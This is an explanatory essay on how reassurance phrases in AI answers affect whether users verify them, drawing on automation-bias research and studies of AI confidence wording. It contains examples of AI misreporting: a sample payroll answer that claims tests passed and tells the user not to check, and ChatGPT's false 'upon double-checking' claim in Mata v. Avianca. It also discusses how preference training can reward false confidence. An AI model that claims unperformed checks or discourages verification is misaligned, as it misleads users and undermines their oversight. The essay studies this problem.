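# Reassurance phrases in AI answers and their effect on whether users verify

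## What is a reassurance phrase, and when does it do harm?

A reassurance phrase is any wording in an AI system's answer that suggests the user need not check it, whether or not the suggestion is true. Typical examples are "I'm certain", "all tests pass" and "according to official guidance". These phrases appear in answers from AI assistants like ChatGPT and in the reports that AI agents write after longer work, such as changing a program or searching through documents. These systems run on large language models, which are programs that learn to produce text from huge collections of it. A language model can produce a false statement as fluently as a true one, so a user who cares whether an answer is right has to decide whether to check it. Reassurance phrases can affect that decision. Some are true and save the user work, but others describe checks that never took place.

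Psychologists have studied people's dependence on automated aids for decades. Unlike earlier aids, chat assistants also make statements about their own reliability, in the same confident prose as the rest of their output.

Suppose a user asks an assistant to correct a payroll script that miscalculates overtime, and gets this answer:

> The overtime bug is fixed and the script is ready for Friday's payroll. I'm certain the calculation is now correct. I ran the full test suite and every test passes. The new rule follows official Labor Department guidance. It's a clean, robust solution, so there's no need to go through the code yourself.

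Those five sentences contain six kinds of reassurance.

| Wording | Kind | What could back it |
|---|---|---|
| "fixed", "ready for Friday's payroll" | Announcement of completion | The changed lines, and a run on the case that failed before |
| "I'm certain" | Stated confidence | A record of how often answers this sure have been right |
| "I ran the full test suite" | Claim of checking | The test log, with the version of the script it covers |
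| "follows official Labor Department guidance" | Attribution language | A link to the passage in the guidance |
| "clean, robust solution" | Praise of its own answer | An outside review of the code, at best |
| "no need to go through the code" | Direct advice not to check | Nothing in the answer; it depends on the error rate and on what a mistake would cost this user |

A claim to have checked something, such as by running tests, can be verified against a log. A claim that a rule comes from the guidance is almost as easy to verify, by reading the guidance. Stated confidence is harder to verify because it requires a track record, not just a single document. It also takes many forms. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) examined the output of nine language models and catalogued 76 "strengtheners", such as "I'm 100% certain", and 105 "weakeners", such as "I'm not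 sure, maybe". They grouped answers with no marker separately, as plain statements.

### Claiming support and showing it

The right-hand column of the table lists inspectable evidence, meaning a link, log, test output or document that the user can open to check a claim. The payroll answer contains none, though every sentence in it may be true. A claim is unsupported if the available records contradict it or do not establish it. For example, a log full of failures would contradict "every test passes", while a missing log would leave open whether the tests passed. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026), a study of logged conversations, similarly distinguishes words that suggest evidence from material that a user can inspect.

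An early, well-documented case comes from *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal lawsuit against an airline. According to the court's order, a lawyer named Schwartz used decisions that ChatGPT had invented, and they went into a court filing. He asked the chatbot whether one of them, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, was real, and then asked for its source. Hackaday's *ChatGPT v. the Legal System* (2023) reproduces the reply, which opens with an apology for earlier confusion. The next sentence starts "Upon double-checking, I found that the case" and says that the case exists and is in the legal databases Westlaw and LexisNexis. Both the claim of checking and the attribution language in that sentence were false.

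The reply also gave a full citation, which looked like evidence a user could check. The court did check it and found a different case there. But Schwartz could not easily look in the places the reply pointed to, because his firm had no Westlaw or LexisNexis account and its own research service gave it only limited access to federal cases.

The case shows that an assistant can falsely claim to have checked its answer, but it is less clear whether the reassurance stopped Schwartz from checking. He first told the court that ChatGPT had "assured the reliability of its content", but later said that the exchange had confirmed suspicions he already held. The judge treated these shifting explanations as evidence of bad faith.

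### Verification, trust and reliance

Verification is whatever the user does to test an answer, such as opening a source, searching elsewhere, rerunning the code, or asking for proof. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, define it by its goal of determining whether the answer is correct. Some of these acts test an answer more thoroughly than others. Schwartz sensibly asked for a source, but he asked the same system that had made up the case.

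People can rely on a system without trusting it much, because trust is an attitude and reliance is an act. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) describes trust as a willingness to be vulnerable, based on good expectations of someone else, and notes that people also rely on systems for other reasons, such as saving time. A payroll clerk with little faith in the script may still run it unread because it is late on Thursday. To an observer, this looks the same as deep trust, and it can also look the same as a considered decision to accept the risk. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) faults outcome-based measures for failing to separate "active rational reliance" from "passive blind compliance".

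Overreliance means accepting an AI's answer when it is wrong. Underreliance means rejecting an answer that is right, which *The Decision to Verify* (2026) argues can do as much harm. Both definitions depend on how the decision turned out, which Fok and Weld think is a mistake. They imagine a person who gets 60% of some task right and an AI that gets 99.999% right. If the person is unsure, they should follow the AI, yet on the rare occasion when it errs, following it counts as overreliance under the usual definition. Fok and Weld would instead judge the decision by whether the AI was likely to do better than the person at the time. I think that standard is better for reassurance phrases too, because one misled user is weak evidence that a phrase does harm.

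 What counts is the effect of checking less whenever the phrase appears, over many answers, good and bad.

Preference training can also teach a model to reassure. It adjusts the model to produce answers that raters score or rank higher. The raters compare pairs of answers to the same prompt. They may be people or AI graders, which are language models that judge other models' work; *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists both among the sources of such labels. Because raters cannot judge every answer that a model produces in training, developers fit a reward model, which predicts the raters' choices and gives each answer a score r. Under the standard Bradley–Terry formula, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets out, the chance that raters prefer answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). Suppose raters pick the more reassuring of two otherwise equal answers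 60% of the time. The fitted scores then differ by about 0.4 in favour of reassurance, and training pushes the model towards the higher score whether or not the reassurance is true. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a rater may reward confidence in a wrong answer.

### When checking pays

Checking takes effort, so a sensible user does not check everything. A simple rule is to check when

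q × d × L > c

where q is the chance of an error as the user believes it to be, d is the chance that a check catches the error, L is the loss from an error that slips through, and c is the cost of checking. The left side is the loss that a check prevents on average. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, work with a fuller version, in which the user also chooses how hard to look and has to redo the work after catching an error.

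Suppose an error takes 200 minutes to undo, and a 5-minute check catches nine errors in ten. Checking a wrong answer then saves 180 minutes on average (d × L), so a check is worthwhile whenever the user thinks the chance of error is above 5/180, or about 2.8%. A user who thinks 10% of such answers are wrong expects a check to save 18 minutes, and checks. If a reassurance phrase lowers that estimate to 2%, the expected saving drops to 3.6 minutes, less than the check takes, and the user stops checking.

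Whether that was a good thing depends on the true error rate. If it is still 10%, checking would have taken 7 minutes on average, 5 for the check and 2 lost to errors it misses, while not checking loses 20. If the true rate is 1%, checking would have taken 5.2 minutes and not checking loses 2, so true reassurance saves effort. Reassurance does harm when it lowers the believed error rate by more than the true rate has fallen and, in this simple model, only if it also makes the user stop checking. A phrase that lowers the believed error rate from 40% to 10% may be baseless, but it does no harm in this model because the user still checks.

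By Bayes' rule, a reassurance phrase justifies lowering a user's estimate of the chance of error from 10% to 2% only if it appears about 5.4 times as often on right answers as on wrong ones. An assistant that ends every answer with "I've double-checked this" gives the user no reason to change the estimate. A true claim of checking can justify the lower estimate in another way because, unlike saying "I'm certain", running tests and fixing what fails makes the answer more accurate.

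Inspectable evidence changes a different part of the rule by making checks faster. If a link to the exact passage cuts c from 5 minutes to 1, and the check is just as good, the threshold falls to about 0.6%, so the user who believes the error rate is 2% now checks. The average time lost becomes 3 minutes if the true rate is 10% and 1.2 minutes if it is 1%, so the user saves time in both cases. Fok and Weld give the example of a maze. If an AI only answers that a way out exists, a person must either believe it or solve the maze, but if it also draws the path, the person can check the answer by tracing it.

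People do seem to respond to these costs and benefits. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reports five experiments in which 731 participants solved mazes with help from a simulated AI. Overreliance fell when the AI's explanations were easier to check and when correct answers paid more. Those experiments changed c and L, but a reassurance phrase mostly affects q. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) changed q directly, using an AI model to review figures in short business briefs that another AI had drafted. When the reviewer was told that the drafter erred ten times less often than it really did, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of briefs instead of none. The prompt spelled out the costs, which people rarely have in front of them, so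 this tests the logic more than it tests human behaviour.

Lijo also calculates how much time users lose by misjudging the error rate when they can choose how long to check. In one worked case, an error takes 5 minutes to find on average. A user who thinks the error rate is a tenth of its true value, but still checks a little, appears to save about 12 minutes per task but loses 33.5 minutes once the missed errors are counted. A user who overestimates the error rate tenfold loses only about 7 minutes.

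Users can also be slow to correct a misplaced belief. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) assumes in its simulation that users learn the truth about an AI only when they verify, so a user who stops checking no longer gets the evidence that would lead them to start again. Gathering that evidence takes many checks. By the statistical rule that Lijo uses, a user in the payroll example would have to check 107 answers of the same kind thoroughly, and find them all correct, to be 95% confident that the error rate was below 2.8%.

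A user may skip a check for reasons other than a reassurance phrase. The L in the rule is the user's own loss, and other people often bear most of the loss from an error. A clerk who bears only 40 of the 200 minutes expects a check to save 3.6 minutes, and so skips it even without any reassurance. Huang and colleagues show that such workers can rationally let quality fall, even with no mistaken beliefs about the AI.

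Users will meet both true and false reassurances and can't tell them apart by reading. Suppose some reassured answers have a 1% error rate and the others 10%. With the figures above, trusting the phrase is worthwhile as long as fewer than about one in five reassured answers belong to the worse group, so it matters how often claims of checking are false.

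## Why do people stop checking machines that usually work?

Pilots and control-room operators used automated aids long before chat assistants existed. The aids were nearly always right, and psychologists wanted to know how people responded to the rare errors. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of looking for and weighing other information. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), who had pilots of computerised aircraft fly test scenarios, called it a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". Complacency, a related term, means monitoring or cross-checking an automated system too little.

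Researchers sort the resulting mistakes into errors of omission and errors of commission. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the aid did not flag it. In a commission error, a person follows the aid when it is wrong. Suppose a payroll clerk asks an assistant to review a script. The clerk makes an omission error by overlooking a bug that the review left out, and a commission error by installing a faulty fix that the assistant recommended. Reassurance such as "I found no other problems" could encourage the first error, and "this fix is correct" could encourage the second.

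### Flying with an imperfect aid

In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka tested whether an automated aid causes people to miss events (omission errors) or whether they would have missed the same events without it. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes. While using a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, they had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a waypoint on a map. Half of them had an automated monitor that announced these events and recommended a response. Skitka told this group that the monitor could miss events or give wrong instructions, but that the gauges and the map were always accurate. Out of 100 events, the monitor failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six.

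Students with the monitor missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Those with the monitor also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the correct information was on the same screen.

Even so, the monitor helped on balance. On the other 88 events, students who had it responded correctly 83 times, against 72 for those who didn't, and over all 100 events they scored 88.7 against 83.7. A student who always obeyed the monitor would have scored 88, more than the students who worked without it, which largely explains why people stop checking. But this scoring treats all mistakes as equally serious. If a mistake on one of the twelve events that the monitor got wrong were more than about 1.8 times as serious as a mistake on a routine event, the students would have been better off without it.

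Students who used the monitor may have made errors partly because watching the gauges and waypoints seemed less like their job. Those who made more errors tended to agree that the monitor let them off-load responsibility for this task. Too much faith in the monitor does not explain the errors well. When Skitka asked afterwards, the students estimated on average that it had announced 81% of events, when the true figure was 94%. People who overestimate the chance of an error should, if anything, check too much, but these students still missed a good deal.

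Telling people to check did little in a second experiment by Skitka, in which 144 students flew alone or in pairs. Some learned in training that they must verify every instruction from the monitor, and half of the crews saw the word "Verify" beside each one. Neither measure had a detectable effect on errors, nor did having a second crew member. Commission errors fell only when training explained automation bias, both kinds of error and how to avoid them. Crews who got this explanation made 2.59 commission errors out of six, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but they made no fewer omission errors. Many chat products carry a standing notice that AI can make mistakes. This notice resembles the "Verify" prompt, so Skitka's result gives little reason to expect it to have much effect.

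### Which readings operators opened

Skitka's experiments recorded how people responded to the monitor, but not whether they had looked at the gauges first. Dietrich Manzey's group in Berlin used a task that records this directly. An operator supervises the life-support system of a simulated spacecraft. When something breaks, an aid displays a diagnosis, and the operator decides which repair to order. The readings that would confirm or refute the diagnosis are hidden, and each appears for ten seconds when the operator clicks on it. The researchers determined beforehand which readings were relevant to each diagnosis, so they could calculate from the log what share of them an operator checked before accepting it.

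*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) analysed how 23 engineering students used a diagnostic aid. On average, they opened 60% of the readings relevant to a diagnosis. After eleven correct diagnoses, the aid gave a false one, and 74% of the students followed it. While the aid was still working properly, these students had opened 49% of the relevant readings, compared with 89% for those who later caught the false diagnosis.

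Not checking doesn't explain every error people make with automated aids. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (2012), Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch gave 42 students an aid and warned them to check its diagnoses. The aid gave 18 correct diagnoses and then a false one. Eighteen of the students followed the false diagnosis, while 13 of 14 students working without an aid diagnosed the same fault correctly. Of the 18 who followed it, 11 had opened every reading they needed to see that the aid was wrong.

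The timing of the clicks suggests what happened. Students who caught the error spent longer on each reading once the readings contradicted the aid. Students who missed it spent no longer than they had on earlier, correct diagnoses. To test this further, Manzey and colleagues ran a second experiment with 88 students, in which they stopped the simulation right after the decision and asked what each student had seen. Eleven had followed a false diagnosis:

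- Six had not opened all the necessary readings.
- Four had opened them all but could not report them correctly. Three of these recalled a nitrogen flow as normal when it was much lower.
- One knew that the readings contradicted the aid, followed it anyway, and could give no clear reason.

The researchers call the middle pattern "looking-but-not-seeing". The numbers are very small, but only four of the 77 students who caught the error could not recall all the readings they had checked.

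In a 2010 review, Parasuraman and Manzey treated complacency and most automation bias as effects of attention. On this view, a person doing several tasks at once shifts attention away from the one the machine seems to be handling. They may still go through the checking routine without paying attention to it. Clicks on source links are therefore not a reliable measure of verification, because a user can open the right page and still not notice that it contradicts the answer.

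Students in the 2012 study also checked less when checking took more effort. They made 97.6% of the necessary checks when a diagnosis needed only two readings, and 91.1% when they also had to intervene in the system and watch the result. This drop was steepest among students whose aid would carry out the whole repair once they confirmed the diagnosis. These students also chose the correct repair faster, in about 21 seconds, compared with 28 for those who had to do the repair by hand. Users are in a similar position when an AI agent proposes a change and waits for approval. However, the three kinds of aid did not differ reliably in how many students followed the false diagnosis.

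### What people learn from a failure

Manzey and colleagues expected people to check an aid less the longer it worked, because each time they skip a check and nothing goes wrong, they become more likely to skip the next one. Their second experiment did not support this. Of the students who had seen five correct diagnoses in a row, 13.6% followed the false one at the end, compared with 11.4% of those who had seen twenty. However, the whole session lasted at most two hours, and such habits may take months to form.

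Seeing the aid fail once had a much clearer effect. Half of the students received a false diagnosis from it at the start of the session. When the aid failed at the end, two of these 44 students followed it, compared with nine of the 44 who had never seen it fail. All of them had been told in training that the aid was not perfect, so experiencing a failure made the difference.

Students' trust ratings fell sharply after the early failure and rose slowly as the aid worked properly again, but their checking did not decline. Those who had seen the early failure kept opening about 97% of the necessary readings, compared with 92% for the others. The trust ratings alone would have suggested that the lesson was wearing off.

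In two experiments, people who experienced one kind of failure in training became more careful only about that kind. Bahner and colleagues trained half of their students with an aid that failed to announce two of ten faults, and only told the other half that failures could occur. When the aid later missed a fault, 80% of the students who had only been told about failures missed it too, compared with 18% of those who had experienced them. The gap had almost closed by the next missed fault, because by then everyone had experienced one. The training did not affect how thoroughly students checked the aid's diagnoses, or how many followed the one that was false. In an earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hüper, false diagnoses in training made people check diagnoses more carefully, but did not make them watch the system more closely while the aid was silent.

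If the same holds for AI assistants, a user who catches an invented citation may start checking citations but still run the assistant's code without reading it. That would be sensible if the code were more reliable than the citations, but not if the user just hadn't come across an error in the code yet.

### Confident advisers

The Berlin aid displayed its diagnosis without any statement of confidence. Human advisers do express confidence, so research on advice is more relevant to reassurance phrases. The confidence heuristic is the habit of treating a more confident adviser as a more accurate one. It is often reasonable, because people who sound sure tend to be right somewhat more often, but the link can be weak.

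Judge-adviser experiments measure how far advice moves people. A participant makes an estimate, receives advice and may then revise. The score is

|final estimate − first estimate| ÷ |advice − first estimate|

so 0 means that the participant ignored the advice and 1 means that they adopted it completely. Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, used this score with an invented adviser whose confidence had nothing to do with its accuracy. Participants estimated people's weights from head-and-shoulders photographs and earned lottery tickets for getting close. The adviser was either about 95% sure or about 30% sure on average, and was either right on all five photographs or wrong on all five.

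In their second experiment, with 377 participants, Sah and colleagues also varied feedback. Some participants were told after each photograph whether the adviser had been right, and others were never told. A third group could buy this information for one lottery ticket, and they could earn at most two tickets per photograph.

| Feedback on the adviser | Score with a confident adviser | Score with an unconfident adviser |
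|---|---|---|
| Free | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| None | 0.93 | 0.60 |
| For sale | 0.77 | 0.54 |

When feedback was free, the difference in the first row was too small to rule out chance, and participants were influenced by the adviser's accuracy. Participants without feedback could not tell good advice from bad, and went by the adviser's confidence. Those who had to pay for feedback also followed the confident adviser more.

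Confidence also reduced checking. Among participants who could buy feedback, 53% of those with the unconfident adviser did so at least once, compared with 35% of those with the confident one. The adviser's confidence was no guide to accuracy, and it made people less likely to find that out. Buying feedback is not quite the same as verifying an answer, because the feedback came only after participants had committed to an estimate. It let them check the adviser's record, at a price of up to half their possible winnings.

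### When a confident source turns out to be wrong

*Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues, 2007) found that an error does more damage to a witness who was confident about it than to one who was not. According to The Psychologist, people in the experiment at first believed the more confident of two witnesses to a car accident. After learning that both had made a mistake about what they had been doing earlier that day, they found the unconfident witness more credible. MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney explain this by calibration, the match between how sure a source sounds and how often it is right. People assume confidence is a good guide until they get evidence about a particular source, and then they rely on the evidence.

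The weight-guessing experiments support this only in part. With free feedback, participants rated a confident adviser who was always wrong as less credible than an unconfident adviser who was equally wrong (2.39 against 2.98). But Sah and colleagues found no matching difference in how far participants moved towards the advice. Exposing the advisers' errors removed the advantage of sounding confident, but detectably reversed it only in the credibility ratings.

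Learning to discount a speaker's confidence after a mistake also takes mental effort. *You Seem Certain but You Were Wrong Before*, a paper on how preschoolers judge speakers, describes an earlier study with two witnesses who were each right once and wrong once. One was confident both times, and the other was confident only when right. Adults later believed the second witness, but adults who were busy with another task believed the first, as did five- and six-year-old children. Many people turn to an AI assistant because they are busy, so they may respond to its confidence in the same way.

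### Do users of AI get this feedback?

To lose faith in a confident assistant, a user has to find out that an answer was wrong and connect the error with how sure the answer sounded. In the spacecraft task, the warning light stays red after a wrong repair order, so the operator soon knows. Some wrong AI answers are just as easy to spot, such as code that crashes when the user runs it, but many aren't. A slightly wrong overtime rule may never be noticed, or may be noticed only months later, when an employee complains. By then the user may not remember whether the assistant said it was certain.

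Users can look for errors themselves, but reassurance may discourage them from doing so. The closest match for answers of this kind in the weight-guessing experiment is the group without feedback, where confidence had the most influence. Developers also replace their models every few months, so what a user has learned about one version's reliability may not hold for the next.

The older error rates do not transfer directly to AI answers. The spacecraft could break in only nine ways, and the operators had trained for hours on all of them. They knew which readings to open, could trust them, and could see each one with a click. A user with a page of legal or medical advice first has to work out what would count as a check, then find a source and understand it, which should make checking rarer. But a user may have more at stake than a student in a laboratory, and may know the subject well enough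 to notice a wrong answer without looking anything up.

Wrong advice from modern AI also pulls people away from answers they would otherwise have got right. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) found that radiologists at every level of experience read mammograms less accurately when given wrong suggestions they believed came from an AI system. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) warn in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that the same bias can erode a user's ability to control an AI system, even when an organisation has put a person in charge of it as a safeguard.

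In the flight and spacecraft experiments, many people followed an aid's wrong answer that came with no reassurance. An experiment on reassuring wording therefore needs a comparison group that sees the same answer without the reassurance. Otherwise, researchers will blame the wording for errors that people would have made anyway.

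## Does confident wording make people check less?

Several experiments with language models include such a comparison group. Participants see the same answer in more and less certain wording, but most of the experiments do not record whether they check it. Some measure how likely participants think the answer is to be right, and others measure how often participants' final answers match the AI's. Only three of the experiments described here logged the links or pages that participants opened.

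Agreement doesn't show whether someone checked an answer, because people can agree after checking or reject it without checking. A payroll clerk might read the official guidance and then agree with the assistant's answer, while a colleague rejects it on a hunch. An experiment that measures reliance by agreement would count the clerk as reliant and the colleague as careful, even though only the clerk checked.

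None of these experiments measured whether people check a confident answer less often than the same answer stated plainly, so the evidence on whether "I'm certain" reduces checking is indirect.

### Which openings people say they would rely on

Zhou and colleagues set up a trivia game in which an AI called Marvin helped with obscure national capitals. In the first version, 25 people each saw 106 questions. For each question, they saw the opening words of Marvin's answer, such as "I'm certain it's", but not the capital. They then chose whether to rely on Marvin or look the answer up later.

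| Opening words | Share of people who would rely on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I know it's" | 100% |
| "I'm 100% certain it's" | 96% |
| "I am sure it's" | 84% |
| "I'm fairly confident it's" | 72% |
| "I think it's" | 44% |
| "Maybe it's" | 16% |
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |

On average, people would rely on 89.4% of confident openings and 9.5% of doubtful ones. They would also rely on 86.3% of plain statements that expressed neither, such as "The answer is". People apparently took these plain statements as certain. If they read real answers the same way, deleting "I'm certain" from an assistant's reply would do little to make them check more.

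The game probably exaggerates the influence of wording, because participants had no other basis for their decisions. They also only had to say they would look something up, which takes less effort than doing it.

In later versions, three new groups of 25 played 50 rounds with complete answers and were told after each round whether they had chosen well. Relying on a right answer earned a point, relying on a wrong one lost a point, and looking the answer up scored zero. In one group, Marvin's answers sounded confident only when they were right and doubtful only when they were wrong. After about 20 rounds, these players relied on 99% of the confident answers and about 1% of the doubtful ones.

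A second group saw five confident wrong answers in the first 20 rounds. These players chose well in 76% of the early rounds and in only 86% of the last 30, although Marvin's wording matched its accuracy again by then. A third group instead saw five right answers in doubtful wording. They did worse at first (66%) but recovered almost completely (98%). False confidence therefore did more lasting damage than false doubt. The scores are somewhat inflated because Zhou and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring fifth of players to exclude people who were not trying.

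### Felt confidence and changed answers

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) came close to measuring how often users think AI answers are wrong. They showed 301 people questions with a model's answer and explanation, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. They then compared these estimates with the probability the model had assigned to the answer, a number ordinary users never see.

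Steyvers and colleagues found that people who read AI models' normal explanations overestimated how often the answers were right. The models' own probabilities matched their real accuracy better than people's estimates did, a difference the researchers call the calibration gap. The probabilities also separated right answers from wrong ones better than people could, which they call the discrimination gap.

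A second experiment used explanations of three lengths, some opening with a phrase like "I am sure the answer is A" and others with "I am not sure the answer is A". According to a summary by the researchers' university, UC Irvine (2025), surer wording made people more confident in the answer. Longer explanations did too, even when the extra length added no accuracy. An answer can therefore reassure people without containing a reassurance phrase. Both gaps narrowed when the wording matched the model's own probabilities.

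People's overestimates of the models' accuracy depend partly on the choice of questions. Steyvers and colleagues picked questions from across the range of the models' confidence, including many on which the models were unsure. The three models, GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and a small version of GPT-4o, got 50% to 63% of them right, so anyone who judged by experience with easier questions would have guessed too high. The choice of questions does not create the same problem for the effect of wording, which was measured by comparing versions of the explanations. But the experiment measured only people's estimates, not whether they checked less when they believed the error rate was lower.

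Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) measured whether people change their answers in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*. In their experiment, 184 people solved 20 logic puzzles alone, then saw a simulated AI's advice labelled high, medium or low confidence, and could revise their answers. The AI was right on ten puzzles. The advice raised participants' accuracy by 20 percentage points when the label fitted, with high confidence on right advice or low confidence on wrong advice. When the label was reversed, accuracy rose by only 2 points.

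This difference follows almost automatically if labels sway people, because following a confident label helps only when the advice is right. For a more direct measure, Fregosi and colleagues looked at puzzles that participants first solved correctly and the AI then got wrong. They used an odds ratio to compare how often people gave up their right answer with how often they kept it. The ratio was 0.46 when the wrong advice carried a high-confidence label and 0.14 when it carried a low-confidence label. Both are below 1, so people kept their right answer more often than they gave it up, even against confident advice.

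Expressing low confidence can also make people reject a correct answer. When participants started out wrong and the AI was right, the equivalent ratio for rejecting the advice was 0.53 with a high-confidence label and 5.96 with a low-confidence one.

The paper also reports an odds ratio of 0.46 for miscalibrated advice, but this comes from the same trials and is not a second finding, because wrong advice counted as miscalibrated exactly when its label was "high". A more serious problem is that every participant saw the same puzzles with the same labels, so the wrong answers labelled "high" may have been more tempting than those labelled "low", regardless of their labels. The experiment also did not measure whether people reworked a puzzle before accepting the advice, so it shows how labels affect acceptance but not checking.

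### Does "I'm not sure" send people to other sources?

In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) recorded agreement, how confident people felt, and some checking in one experiment. They gave 404 people eight hard yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any source they liked. One group had no AI. The others saw answers with links, which the researchers had collected from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing in July 2023. Half of the answers were wrong.

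One of the three groups with AI saw every answer stated plainly. In the second, half of the answers opened with first-person doubt, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". In the third, half opened with impersonal doubt, such as "It's not clear, but it seems". The hedges appeared on right and wrong answers alike, so they gave no information about accuracy.

First-person hedges lowered agreement with the AI from 80.9% to 74.8%, and confidence in its answers from 3.95 to 3.66 on a five-point scale. They also helped people catch errors. On questions the AI got wrong, people were right 33.0% of the time if they saw only plain answers, 47.8% if they saw first-person hedges, and 64.7% if they had no AI. The hedges therefore closed a little under half of the accuracy gap between people who saw plain answers and people without AI. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects, which could be due to chance.

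The results for checking are less clear. Neither kind of hedge detectably changed how often a group clicked the links or reported searching the web. Within the first-person group, people reported doing their own search for 34.1% of the hedged answers and 23.0% of the unhedged ones. But their logged link clicks were, if anything, slightly less common on hedged answers.

Those reports of searching need some caution, because people's reports about links did not match the log in Kim and colleagues' study. People said they had based their answer on reading the linked sources for 64% to 72% of questions, depending on the group, but they had clicked a link for only 31% to 35%. Some may have counted reading the list of links as reading the sources. One participant accepted an answer whenever the title of a link agreed with it.

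Seeing an AI answer affected how often people searched the web far more than the answer's wording did. People without AI reported a web search for 92.9% of questions, compared with 19.1% for people who saw plain AI answers. This 74-point gap overstates the loss of checking, since people could read the links in the AI's answers instead of searching, but it is much larger than the 11-point gap between hedged and unhedged answers.

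Seeing hedges on some answers may also make people warier of answers without them. When the AI gave a wrong answer without a hedge, people in the first-person group were right 43.6% of the time, about ten points more than people who never saw a hedge. People who saw impersonal hedges showed no such increase (32.8%). Kim and colleagues did not test this comparison, and the samples are small. If the effect is real, comparing hedged with unhedged answers within one group understates the effect of hedging.

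First-person hedges also made people less willing to use the system. Intention to use it averaged 2.91 out of 5 with these hedges, compared with 3.25 for plain answers and 3.36 for impersonal hedges. Developers who want people to keep using their product therefore have a reason to avoid the wording that best reduced overreliance.

### When a display of doubt replaces checking

*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) adapted this design and logged both link clicks and web searches. Its 192 participants had used language models before, and most had a degree, but none worked in medicine. Each answered eight medical questions with the help of prepared answers from GPT-4o mini, half of which were wrong. Before deciding, participants could follow the answer's links or use a Google search panel on the same page.

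The answers had the same content for everyone, but the display of uncertainty differed between four groups of 48:

- One group saw no uncertainty.
- One saw a bar with a single score for the whole answer.
- One saw a diagram that broke the answer into a central claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own score.
- One saw red shading on individual words, darker where the model had given the word a lower probability.

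| Outcome | No uncertainty | Whole answer | Each step | Each word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clicked a link (log) | 55.7% | No detectable change | 31.8% | No detectable change |
| Searched the web (log) | 34.2% | No detectable change | 24.7% | No detectable change |
| Agreed with the AI | 67.4% | 65.7% | 66.9% | 73.0% |
| Confidence in the AI (1–5) | 3.58 | 3.50 | 3.44 | 3.62 |
| Confidence in own answer (1–5) | 4.25 | 4.09 | 3.96 | 4.16 |
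| Correct answers | 65.7% | 61.7% | 64.6% | 64.8% |

People who saw a diagram of the uncertainty for each step clicked links on far fewer questions and searched less than people who saw no uncertainty, but they agreed with the AI about as often. Researchers who measured only agreement would have concluded that the diagram had no effect. They would also have had reason to think that word shading, which raised agreement, made people check less, but there is no sign of that in the log.

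The diagram reduced checking without making people more confident in the AI, and it made them less confident in their own answers, so the usual account of reassurance does not explain the drop. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people treated the diagram as a form of "internal verification" and used it in place of outside sources. The timing fits this explanation, because people with the diagram took about as long per question as everyone else. They may have spent time studying the diagram while others followed links and searched.

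Participants' comments after the task are consistent with this. Of those who had seen some form of uncertainty but did not verify the answer, twelve had used the diagram, five the single score and four the shading. Some of them said they trusted the AI, and others said the answer already covered everything important. The scores did prompt other participants to check. One wrote that at around 50% "I had to really dig" to check the answer.

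The experiment does not quite establish that a model's honest statement of doubt can replace verification. The model rated its own claims to produce the scores in the diagram, and Villavicencio and colleagues did not calibrate those scores against its actual accuracy. Such ratings are often overconfident. Also, no group saw the diagram without the scores, so seeing the arguments for and against an answer may have been enough to satisfy people, whatever the scores were.

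The evidence is also stronger for links than for searches. The 95% confidence intervals for link clicks do not overlap (21% to 42% with the diagram, 45% to 66% with no uncertainty shown), while those for searches do. The researchers compared three displays with the baseline on about ten outcomes, so one or two differences could reach significance by chance. But clicks and searches both fell with the diagram, and people who saw it also reported relying on the AI more, so chance is less likely to explain the whole pattern.

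Less checking did not detectably reduce accuracy, probably because checking did not help much on questions this hard. One participant described verifying answers carefully and feeling very confident, but got only half of them right. The same drop in checking could do much more harm on the payroll script, where running the tests would expose most errors.

### Users who always check and users who never do

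Whether someone checks an answer may depend more on the person than on the answer. *The Decision to Verify* reports an experiment in which 199 people answered six factual questions with the help of a chatbot that was wrong half the time. A browser extension recorded the pages they visited. It recorded ordinary web pages on all six questions for 82 people and on none for 63. Only the other 54 checked some questions and not others.

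People were not detectably more likely to open a web page when the chatbot's answer was wrong than when it was right. Their trust in chatbots predicted checking much better. In the paper's statistical model, one standard deviation more trust cut a given person's odds of opening an ordinary web page to about a fifteenth of what they were. The difference across the whole sample is smaller because people's habits varied so much. By a standard approximation, the odds there fall to a little under half.

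The paper treats trust in the chatbot as something people brought to the task, but it measured that trust with a questionnaire afterward. Someone who opened a web page and found that the chatbot was wrong would probably have reported less trust. Ratings of how hard a question was for the chatbot also predicted checking, and they have the same problem. The experiment shows that distrust and checking are correlated, but not which came first.

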